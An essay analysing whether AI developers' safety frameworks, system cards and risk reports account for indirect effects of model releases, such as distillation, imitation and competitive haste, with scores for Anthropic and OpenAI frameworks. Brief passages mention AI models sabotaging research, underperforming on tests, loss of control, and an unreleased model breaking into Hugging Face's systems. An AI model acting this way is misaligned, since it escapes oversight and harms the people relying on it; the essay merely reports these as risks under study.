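# Do AI developers' risk assessments count demonstration effects and other indirect consequences?

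## What risk assessments cover, and what an indirect effect is

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish assessments of those models' risks. In most of them, the developer considers whether its own model could help a user with a biological weapon, be stolen, or act against the wishes of the people running it. But a release also changes what other people build. Competitors learn from the model that something is possible, copy it, train their own models on its answers, or cite its sales to raise money, and some of the resulting models may do harm.

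Most published assessments leave out these indirect effects, but a few mention them. For its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI asked forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect the pace of AI development elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a page on "acceleration dynamics". Neither gives a figure for the resulting harm, and Anthropic calls the effects "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze".

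### Three kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it does when a model reaches set capability levels. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since published one. The names vary (preparedness framework, frontier safety framework, responsible scaling policy), but the frameworks serve much the same purpose. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a framework should cover how the company finds risks, how much risk it will accept, how it keeps risk below that level, and who decides and checks.

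A typical entry in a framework pairs a capability with a response. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, the company promises safeguards including classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) and security controls against theft. A framework thus lets the developer decide how to respond before it knows what the next model can do.

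A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has chapters on training data, new safeguards, outside testing and the evaluations that Anthropic's framework calls for. A card relates to the developer's decision about whether to release a particular model, and with what protections. Outsiders read the card after that decision, because it comes out with the model.

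In a risk report, a developer regularly assesses the overall risk from all its models. Anthropic's policy calls for a report every three to six months. Each one covers every model on public sale and some that only staff can use, and it must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way, though they thought the contents of Anthropic's reports broadly matched what companies are expected to report under California's law and the EU's code of practice. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in the August 2026 edition, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and discussed an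 internal model that it does not plan to release.

Any of these documents could cover indirect effects, but the right one depends on the effect. The likely reaction to one launch belongs in a system card, while the effect of a company advancing the frontier for several years can be assessed only at the scale of a risk report. Unless the framework requires someone to look for these effects, whoever drafts the document decides whether to include them.

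### One release, followed along five paths

Suppose a developer named Alder releases a model that can find flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. (Alder and the other tree-named companies below are invented.)

System cards mostly cover **direct risk**, the chance of harm from the developer's own model, whether through its users, its theft or its own actions. For example, a customer could get around the model's safeguards and use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The risk would also be direct if a criminal did this after stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model.

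Meanwhile Birch, a rival, has spread its researchers over several projects because nobody there was sure that automated hacking would work. Alder's launch shows that it does, and Birch moves half its staff onto it. In a **demonstration effect** like this one, others act differently because a model has shown that a capability, a method or a market exists. Birch has received nothing from Alder except the news of the launch. Birch's engineers may also work out, from Alder's publications and the model's behavior, how Alder probably trained it. If they rebuild the capability that way, that is **imitation**, which means reproducing a capability from what one can observe or infer, without training on the model's outputs. Anthropic's February report includes this possibility when it refers to other developers' "inferring paths to capability improvement from studying our models".

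Cedar opens thousands of accounts, asks Alder's model millions of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. This is **distillation**, training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in an issue brief that malicious actors can use distillation to copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures. If a criminal uses Cedar's model to attack the hospital, Alder's safeguards don't apply.

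An **investment signal** occurs when a release or its revenue leads others to put more money, chips or staff into AI. For example, investors see Alder's sales, conclude that there is money in automated hacking tools, and give Dogwood a billion dollars, even though Dogwood has no product yet. Reserving computing power can have a similar effect without any investor seeing a sales figure. Anthropic counts its own advance reservations among the things that may speed up the field, since they lead to a greater supply.

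Finally, Elm had a similar model nearly ready and had planned three months of safety testing. It tests for three weeks instead because it is afraid of losing its customers to Alder. This is **haste**, which is missing from the channels that Anthropic listed in February. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds haste to the list, arguing that people push harder when they are behind, and sees a large effect of this kind on OpenAI.

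Everything after the hospital attack by Alder's own customer is an **indirect effect**: a consequence of building or releasing a model that comes about through the choices of other developers, investors or governments. Several of these effects lead to **acceleration**, meaning that other developers reach a capability earlier than they would have without the release. Acceleration is only part of the problem, though one can at least imagine measuring it in months. Elm's model arrives about ten weeks early, but the larger harm may come from the tests Elm skipped.

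Whether an effect is direct or indirect depends on whose model does the damage and who decided to build or fund that model. It can't depend only on whether someone else made a choice, because the customer who attacks the hospital makes one too. Distillation is closest to the boundary between the two, because it starts as an abuse of Alder's product and Alder can fight it with the same sort of account checks that it uses against criminals. Perhaps for that reason, distillation is the only channel on which Anthropic specifically says it hopes to make progress.

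Indirect effects can also be beneficial. Birch might copy Alder's safeguards along with its hacking tool, or a government might see the launch and fund better defenses. Anthropic argues that one purpose of staying at the frontier is to make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt. It also says it isn't obvious whether acceleration raises or lowers risk overall, because a faster pace leaves less time for research and regulation but might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Readers may doubt that these effects balance, especially when the company weighing them profits from the answer. Still, an assessor has to estimate whether an indirect effect raises or lowers risk, as well as how large it is.

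### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the counterfactual

**Absolute risk** is the total risk a model poses, whatever other models exist. Suppose Alder's model, with its safeguards switched on, would create a 1.5% chance per year of a catastrophic cyberattack if it were the only such model in the world. Its absolute risk is still 1.5% per year if a rival sells a similar model.

**Marginal risk** is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. If rivals' models already bring a 2.0% chance per year and Alder's release would raise the total to 2.3%, the marginal risk is 0.3 percentage points, a fifth of the absolute figure. The increase is small because most attackers who would use Alder's model could have used a rival's. Marginal risk depends on the baseline chosen, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several that developers use, including human performance, an earlier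 state of the world and the company's own previous model.

The **counterfactual** is what would have happened if the developer had acted differently. For Alder, it might be a year in which it doesn't release the model, or releases it six months later with less publicity. Nobody can observe that year, so an assessor has to argue for a description of it. A baseline need not be a counterfactual. "The world as it was in 2023" is a baseline taken from the record, but it gives Alder little information about what would happen next year if it held the model back.

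Anthropic uses "absolute" risk in two senses, so the vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. In its February report, the term means the risk that the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In its policy, "remaining absolute risk" means the risk left after mitigations, which traditional safety engineering calls residual risk, as opposed to the inherent risk before any mitigation. Alder's 1.5% is the residual risk from one company's model. Anyone comparing two developers' "absolute" figures should check which quantity each one reported.

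### Accident, misuse and structure

In the 2010s, analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, and accident, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories tend to focus on the last step in a causal chain. They proposed adding structure, meaning the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, which were neither misused nor faulty. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent but still disputed reading, this helped bring on the war.

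Their second example is closer to Elm's case. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. A list of accident risks would have covered the crash, but probably not the competition that led up to it.

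Most indirect effects are structural in this sense, but some are not, and some structural risks are direct. OpenAI's GPT-4 card describes several banks that unintentionally make correlated decisions because they rely on the same model. This risk is structural, but it counts as direct because it arises entirely through the developer's own users. The attack on the hospital with Cedar's distilled model is indirect from Alder's side, although its last step is ordinary misuse. An assessor who has finished the chapters on accident and misuse therefore can't assume that the remaining risks are the indirect ones.

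The structural view is also in tension with attributing indirect effects to one company. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the level of risk would stay basically the same if one agent behaved differently. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. If AI development is like that, Alder's indirect effects are close to zero, because some other company would soon have shown Birch the same thing. Counting these effects assumes that one release can influence other developers enough to be worth estimating. How far that is true presumably depends on the release. A company may demonstrate a lot by releasing a model a year ahead of everyone else's, but it demonstrates very little if three competitors already sell something comparable.

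### Two questions about rivals

A risk assessment can cover both how rivals' models change the risk from Alder's model and how Alder's model changes what rivals do. These two effects are easy to confuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew a similar contrast between AI's effect on its competitive environment and that environment's effect on decisions about AI.

The example above dealt only with how rivals' models change the risk of Alder's. It held the rivals fixed at 2.0% and found that Alder added 0.3 points. Now let them react. Birch redirects its staff, Cedar distills, Elm skips its tests, and the risk from rivals' models rises to 2.6%. If Alder's own model still adds 0.3 points on top, the yearly figures are these:

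| | Risk from rivals' models | Added by Alder's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder holds its model back | 2.0% | none | 2.0% |
| Alder releases, rivals carry on as before | 2.0% | 0.3 points | 2.3% |
| Alder releases, rivals react | 2.6% | 0.3 points | 2.9% |

The release has raised the total by 0.9 percentage points, of which 0.6 are indirect. An assessment that held rivals fixed would have counted only the other 0.3. Under other assumptions, the rivals' reaction could reduce risk. If they copied Alder's safeguards and their own risk fell to 1.7%, the total would be back at 2.0% and the release would have added nothing.

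Because both questions mention competitors, a developer can write several careful pages on the competitive landscape and answer only how rivals' models affect its own risk. That answer usually lowers the developer's risk estimate. If rivals build the same models on the same dates in both of the worlds an assessment compares, the assessment has left out their reactions.

A developer's rivals react to its policies as well as its models. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 partly because it thought that pausing while others continued could leave the world less safe. Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

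Anthropic's policy describes marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower, "keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because a developer's own release can increase the risk from other systems. Of the 2.6% that comes from rivals after Alder's release, 0.6 points exist because Alder released its model, and Alder could have avoided them. If Alder launches a successor the following year and compares it with rivals' models at that time, the baseline will include those 0.6 points, and the successor will look safer as a result.

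## Checking a safety framework for indirect effects

The safety framework is the first of the three kinds of document to check, because it sets out what later system cards and risk reports must contain. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their frameworks, so anyone can do the check. Each is about twenty pages long, and only a few passages matter much for this purpose.

### The procedure

Start by writing down the version and its date, because frameworks change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Then find four passages:

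1. The definition of risk. Does it cover only harm from the developer's own models, or harm from AI in general?
2. The list of threats. Follow each threat from the model to the harm, and see whether any of the routes passes through another developer.
3. The required contents of later documents. Do the people who write them have to describe how others will react to a release?
4. The decision rule. Which findings would make the developer delay, restrict or cancel a release, and could a reaction by rivals be one of them?

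The reader can use these passages to score each of the five channels (demonstration effect, imitation, distillation, investment signal and haste) on a four-step scale. For distillation, the score is **not mentioned** if the framework of Alder, the invented developer, contains nothing about outsiders training on the answers of Alder's model. A sentence such as "rivals may train on our outputs" raises the score to **mentioned**. The score is **estimated** if the framework requires someone to estimate the size of the effect, such as how many months Cedar would gain. It is **used in the decision** only if a different estimate could change the decision, for example because Alder has promised to limit access whenever the gain exceeds three months.

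An estimate needn't be a number. "Weeks, probably, because two rivals are already close" is an estimate, since later events could prove it wrong.

A passage counts only if it describes how the developer's own conduct affects someone else's. Many passages about competitors describe the reverse. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, partly by considering "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models. This passage is about how rivals affect OpenAI's risk, so it gets no score.

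Searching for likely words produces many false hits, though it is a reasonable way to start. "Acceleration" appears in both companies' frameworks, mostly in reference to AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI's framework uses "distilled" for models that OpenAI derives from its own larger ones. It also uses "counterfactual", but to compare the help a novice gets with what the tools of 2021 offered, not to consider what would happen if OpenAI withheld the model.

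Readers will disagree about borderline passages, so it helps to show each passage next to its score. Where the right step is in doubt, the scores below use the lower one.

### Scores for Anthropic and OpenAI

The Anthropic text to score is version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic still listed this version as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

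OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls "the foundation", is its own approach to the most serious risks. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to its new model, Astra. The scores therefore use version 2, from April 2025, and cover its main text without the appendices.

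| Channel | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (main text) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration effect | Not mentioned. "Example-setting" refers to safety practices | Not mentioned. The review of "other deployments" covers rivals' effect on OpenAI's risk | Not mentioned. "Market analyses" inform risk assessment, with no stated link to rivals' plans |
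| Imitation | Not mentioned. Anthropic may redact "training methodologies", but as intellectual property | Not mentioned. OpenAI may redact results to protect intellectual property or safety | Not mentioned. Security controls protect weights and data against unauthorized access |
| Distillation | Mentioned. The changelog records that Anthropic dropped a commitment on "distillation attacks" | Not mentioned. "Distilled models" are OpenAI's own | Not mentioned. Rate limits cover access to the parameters of unreleased models |
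| Investment signal | Not mentioned. The threshold for automated research sets aside growth in "headcount, compute" | Not mentioned. No related passage | Not mentioned. No related passage |
| Haste | Mentioned. Commitments about competitors may help avoid a "race to the bottom" | Mentioned. OpenAI keeps its safeguards above a rival's "to avoid a race to the bottom" | Not mentioned. No related passage |

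Three of the fifteen scores are "mentioned", twelve are "not mentioned", and none is "estimated". The scores cover the frameworks of only two of the twelve companies that Williams and Freund counted. They are not evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI or the Chinese developers, whose frameworks need the same check.

### Anthropic's policy, from definition to decision

Anthropic's definition of risk is wide enough to include indirect effects. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as the risk of "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, and doesn't limit the definition to its own models. A risk report must also cover the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions", and a launch that prompts a rival to start work is surely an action. Anthropic also writes in the introduction that what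 matters from society's point of view is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

The list of threats is much narrower, with four entries: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. For the weapons entries, Anthropic recommends that developers show that attackers won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". That covers the customer who attacks a hospital with Alder's model and the thief who does the same. It doesn't cover Birch's engineers, who have neither used the product nor stolen anything. Cedar's case is arguable, because Cedar used the product to train its own model, but the criminal who later attacks the hospital with that model may never have used Alder's.

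The threshold for automated research comes closest to covering acceleration. Anthropic would treat it as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. It would also count as crossed if AI progress became twice as fast as before, automation was plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend pointed to still faster progress. Anthropic distinguishes automation from "increased headcount, compute, or general productivity", and Dogwood's investors are paying for roughly the latter.

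A revision in July 2026 narrowed the threshold further. Anthropic now specifies that steady AI progress wouldn't cross it, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would have been dramatically slower without advanced AI tools. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement, where the concern is that progress itself speeds up. But how much a release accelerates rivals depends on the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. A release could bring several competitors forward by months without visibly changing the overall trend.

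Next come the required contents. Every risk report must include:

- facts: the criteria for choosing which threats to assess, the threats themselves, evidence about each model's capabilities and behavior, the mitigations and how well they work, and "any other considerations material to our risk analysis";
- analysis: the risk that remains from each threat after mitigations, the overall risk, whether the benefits justify the risks, and plans for further monitoring;
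- a review of the past: changes in mitigations since the last report, decisions to use models internally between reports, and changed or missed goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's public list of safety goals.

Anthropic has to include a fourth part, the "marginal risk and ecosystem analysis", in a report only if it has determined that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and it is justifying its decision to go ahead partly by comparison with the risk from other developers' systems.

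When the requirement applies, Anthropic has to describe how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. It could do this thoroughly without considering whether its own releases helped those competitors advance. It also has to explain how the comparison affected its risk assessment, but that explanation concerns only its own reasoning. It has to describe the benefits of keeping its models available or of advancing the frontier, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. It also has to report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

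None of the four items requires Anthropic to assess how its models change what rivals build, copy, fund or rush. The item on benefits comes closest, because it requires Anthropic to discuss contributions to policy, which are indirect effects that work through governments' choices. But no item requires it to discuss harmful effects of this kind. An assessment could therefore meet every requirement while crediting a release with better regulation and omitting that it sped up competitors.

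The conditions are also poorly suited to capturing demonstration effects. If Anthropic were a year ahead of everyone else, it would have little basis for arguing that rivals' models already pose similar risks. It probably wouldn't rely on that comparison, so the ecosystem analysis wouldn't be required, even though this is when rivals would learn the most from its release.

An appendix does cover the case where Anthropic has a large lead. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That argument follows the industry recommendations, which cover users, thieves, insiders and the model's own behavior. Anthropic could therefore make the argument honestly, release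 the model, and still show every rival that such a model can be built. The promise also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the release itself may help end that lead.

Read strictly, the remaining phrase, "any other considerations material to our risk analysis", requires the report to cover acceleration if it is material, but Anthropic decides what is material. Its February report did contain a page on acceleration, so the drafters evidently felt free to go beyond the list of threats. If a later report has no such page, a reader can look through its criteria for choosing threats, which every report must state, for the one that ruled acceleration out. An external reviewer could also raise the omission, but Anthropic guarantees a full external review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold or when the company's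 Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

Anthropic's decision rule is to weigh risks against benefits. If comparison with other developers played a major role, the board and the trust must also approve the report. An indirect effect could in principle change the result of this weighing. However, the rule applies to "identified risks", and nobody has to identify indirect ones, so no channel in Anthropic's column scores above "mentioned".

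The score for haste is based on the appendix about competitors. There, for instance, Anthropic promises that if all its competitors near the same threshold have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, delaying its models if necessary. It hopes such commitments will help prevent a "race to the bottom". The promise addresses how developers affect each other, and it could hold back a release. But it depends on what competitors have done, and doesn't require Anthropic to estimate how many tests a company like Elm would skip because of a Claude launch.

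### The distillation commitment that Anthropic dropped

Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework covered distillation more fully than the current one. They grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the security standard for the basic level, ASL-2, included a commitment to protect against "scaled attacks and distillation attacks". Anthropic removed this commitment in version 2.0, in October 2024, explaining that distillation "remains a concern for more capable models" but that models under ASL-2 safeguards had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds.

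This reasoning works if the danger is that a copier obtains a harmful capability, because a copy of a harmless model should be harmless too. But it leaves out the head start Cedar could gain by using a harmless model's answers to shorten the training of its next model, which might not be harmless. The 2024 change therefore treats distillation much like model theft, where the risk depends on what the stolen model can do, and ignores what the copier can build afterwards.

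In version 3.4, distillation appears only in the record of past changes. The company clearly kept watching for it, since sixteen months after dropping the commitment it could count the accounts and exchanges behind the alleged copying of Claude.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

Under the definition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Like Anthropic's definition, this one doesn't exclude harm that occurs through a rival's model. But the rules for choosing which capabilities to track narrow the framework's scope.

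OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if its risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can describe a causal path to severe harm. It must be measurable through evaluations of capabilities that closely track the potential harm. It must be severe. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome with existing tools (such as those of 2021) and without frontier AI. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

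Alder's demonstration effect meets most of these criteria fairly well. The path from the launch to Birch's reassigned staff, Birch's model and an attack is easy to describe. The harm could be severe and new, and it is arguably beyond remedy because Birch can't unlearn what the launch taught it. But the effect fails on measurability. An evaluation of Alder's model gives the same result whether Alder launches first or fourth, though the demonstration effect might be large if it launches first and close to zero if it launches fourth. A forecast of rivals' plans might capture the difference, but OpenAI's criterion is about capability evaluations.

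In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz makes this objection more generally, writing that the framework "only applies to specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". A company can't easily hold itself to a threshold it has no way to test, but requiring risks to be measurable can exclude even a large effect because it is hard to measure.

OpenAI has a second list, "Research Categories", for areas that don't meet the criteria but still need work. This list is more flexible and explicitly allows capabilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves". But all five entries describe what a model can do or tends to do, such as acting for long periods without direction or underperforming on tests. A competitor's reaction is not a property of the model, so it would not fit well with them.

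The decision rule has the same limits. A model that reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. The framework's two main sets of safeguards are for malicious users and misaligned models, and it also includes security controls. The safeguards include refusals, monitoring and access restrictions, none of which would stop Birch from reading about the launch. To reduce a demonstration effect, OpenAI would have to change when it releases the model or what it publishes, and the framework doesn't list either as a safeguard.

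The framework mentions haste only in the clause on when OpenAI may adjust its safeguards because a rival has released a risky model without comparable ones. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, to avoid a race to the bottom. It must also assess that the change doesn't meaningfully increase "the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI doesn't say that this assessment covers how other companies respond to the change, though a generous reader could score it as "estimated" because overall risk might include their response. The clause is also about weakening safeguards, not releasing a model.

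The score for distillation doesn't cover the appendix on security controls, where a control against outsiders who copy the model would most naturally appear. Scoring the whole document would require checking that appendix too.

The Frontier Governance Framework has a broader definition. OpenAI counts the material risks of severe harm that it can foresee from building, storing, using or releasing its most advanced models. These include the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework then lists four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI describes each by what a model enables or does. From the definition alone, though, one could argue that Alder's launch materially contributes to an attack with Birch's model.

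Two provisions in this framework could cover indirect effects. OpenAI draws on market analyses when it assesses risk, and it documents the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its reasons for accepting a risk might stop holding. A drafter could list "a competitor distills this model" among those conditions. OpenAI's own examples of what might undermine its reasons are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident.

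The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could change these scores, but the two events that preceded it give little reason to expect a new section on rivals' reactions, because both concern direct risk. OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability, and, separately, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI said it no longer fits the systems the company is building. The controls OpenAI describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, also concern its own models: containing them during research, monitoring them in internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release.

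### What a developer may consider outside its framework

A "not mentioned" result means only that the public text omits the effect. People at the company may still have considered it, and both companies have written about it elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that a leading company can pull others toward better safety practices more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that Anthropic has tried to navigate this tension for six years and has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, the company has considered acceleration in real decisions, though outsiders can't tell from its policy how much weight acceleration carried in any of them.

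OpenAI is less direct. It writes in its *Cybersecurity Action Plan* that advanced capabilities diffuse quickly because "techniques spread, competitors adapt, research gaps narrow". This describes the whole field, and estimating how much one release adds to the spread would be a small further step.

A company may also handle a subject in a different document. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, partly because it believed many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and now handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations. Anthropic may do something similar with acceleration. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research as its own policy question, alongside safeguards for particular models. A framework about pace could cover how Anthropic's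 releases affect rivals, or only how fast governments should let everyone go.

High scores would need the same caution. If a framework scored "used in the decision", the developer would have promised to use an estimate, but only its later system cards and risk reports could show whether it did.

Still, it matters whether a consideration is in the framework. A chief executive who weighs acceleration privately can stop doing so without telling anyone. When Anthropic dropped its commitment on distillation, it had to record the change and give a reason, and outsiders can still read and dispute that reason two years later.

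## Checking system cards and risk reports

A developer can assess an indirect effect even if no framework requires it. OpenAI did so in the system card it released with GPT-4 in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published the first safety framework.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

In the card, OpenAI used "acceleration risk" for the danger that companies would race each other, let their safety standards decline and develop powerful AI sooner. The term covers haste like Elm's as well as acceleration itself. To find out how the GPT-4 launch might contribute to this risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good competition records and asked them how changes to the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect concrete indicators of acceleration.

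The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI added that, based on recent launches, quiet publicity may have little effect when a model offers something new that anyone can try. It was presumably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had released with little publicity the previous November.

This design is strong because the forecasters compared the planned launch with other launches OpenAI could have chosen. A forecaster might expect Birch's rival model in June if Alder launches in January, and in August if Alder waits until July. The two-month difference is an estimate of acceleration that no test of Alder's model could have produced.

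OpenAI published only the direction of the forecasts and left out almost everything else an outsider would need to judge them, including the number of forecasters, their questions, the indicators and the probabilities. The published text is consistent with a six-month delay that might have slowed the rest of the field by a week or by several months. Without the indicators, nobody outside OpenAI can compare the forecasts with what happened later.

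OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, the day it published the card, and demonstrated it in a live video. It didn't wait another six months or, by most standards, launch quietly. Concern about acceleration did have some influence, since OpenAI gave it as one reason for spending eight months on safety work before the launch. OpenAI also withheld the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. This made imitation harder but also protected OpenAI's business.

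OpenAI called its approach experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates. Anyone checking a later OpenAI system card should look for new forecasts, and for the questions and numbers missing from the first round.

### The caveat in Anthropic's February report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has four chapters on particular threats, followed by a page on acceleration. There Anthropic lists three ways in which it may help other developers build powerful models faster:

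- Others may distill its models. This violates its terms of service, and it works to prevent it.
- Its intellectual property may leak, or others may study its models and infer how to improve their own.
- It may speed up AI worldwide by showing that AI can make money, which attracts investment, and by reserving computing power, which leads to a greater supply.

This list covers distillation, imitation, the investment signal and one kind of demonstration effect, the proof that a market exists. It leaves out haste.

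Anthropic then explains that these effects matter even if its own safeguards work, because it may be speeding up developers whose models will pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The ratings in the rest of the report can't account for that danger. Anthropic takes rivals' models as given in its marginal ratings, and in its absolute ratings, which it defines as industry-wide, it assumes that rivals have its safeguards. Neither kind of rating covers Cedar, which has a distilled model and no safeguards.

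Anthropic calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk. In its overall verdict, five pages later, Anthropic repeats that the risk from each priority threat is low, adds that acceleration is a "difficult-to-analyze caveat", and says it believes that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". (The sentence with this verdict has a "while" clause and no second half, so Anthropic may have cut a further qualification.) In the executive summary, Anthropic gives the same verdict but leaves out the caveat, which applies to all four threats. It rates the risk from three of them "very low" and the risk from the fourth, new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, "low" with substantial uncertainty.

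Although acceleration is hard to measure, Anthropic could have rated it as it did other uncertain threats. It calls new kinds of weapons "an inherently uncertain threat model" but rates them anyway, and it explains in an appendix that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. Anthropic isn't sure whether acceleration is harmful on balance, whereas helping people make weapons clearly is. That uncertainty justifies giving a wide range, perhaps one that includes a net benefit, but not leaving acceleration out of the summary.

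The appendix also gives Anthropic's criteria for prioritizing threats, which include high and likely damage, a clear role for AI beyond that of other technologies, and plausibility in light of history. None of these obviously rules out acceleration. More broadly, Anthropic keeps the list short because it expects that concentrating on a few risks will produce better safeguards and analysis.

Anthropic expected some rival developers to use Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and assessed the risk that Claude would sabotage research at those companies. Oddly, the three channels don't include the more ordinary possibility that Claude does good work for rivals and speeds them up.

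On the benefits side of the verdict, Anthropic counts cheaper safety practices, which policymakers may then feel able to require, and the credibility it gains by informing people about AI. Many of these benefits are also indirect effects, and Anthropic doesn't estimate their size either. Yet it counts them in favor of continuing, while it treats acceleration as a caveat.

Anthropic says it doesn't need to rely much on the case for benefits while risks are low, and that it may expand the case if risks rise. But this reasoning depends on the low risk ratings, which the caveat qualifies.

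### The June safeguards against rivals

In June 2026, Anthropic acted on the caveat. It released one model as Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted partners, and as Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable's new classifiers look for, among other things, attempts at distillation and requests that would advance frontier language model development, such as help with designing AI chips or the systems that spread training over many machines.

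Anthropic cites the February page on acceleration as the reason for this last safeguard, though it remains uncertain how severe the risk is. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier can also hinder people who ignore them.

The safeguard addresses a route outside the five channels. A rival who asks Claude to debug its training code is using Claude as a tool, not training on its answers or learning from its example. The effect is still indirect because any eventual harm comes from the rival's own model, so a complete check needs a sixth line for it.

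At first Anthropic didn't tell users when the safeguard was triggered. When Fable detected such a request, Anthropic would change the prompt or adjust the model's internal workings to make the model less effective. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the original wording, reproduced in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026). That essay, from the day after the launch, makes several objections, two of which matter most for an assessor. The first is that safety research often resembles frontier development, and safety researchers who couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard were reluctant to use Fable at all. The second is that withholding help from everyone else could concentrate power in the few companies that have the strongest models.

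On June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the card. Flagged requests now go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user can see the switch. This version has drawbacks too. One reader commented under the essay that Fable had switched to Opus during an attempt to check the mathematics in a research paper.

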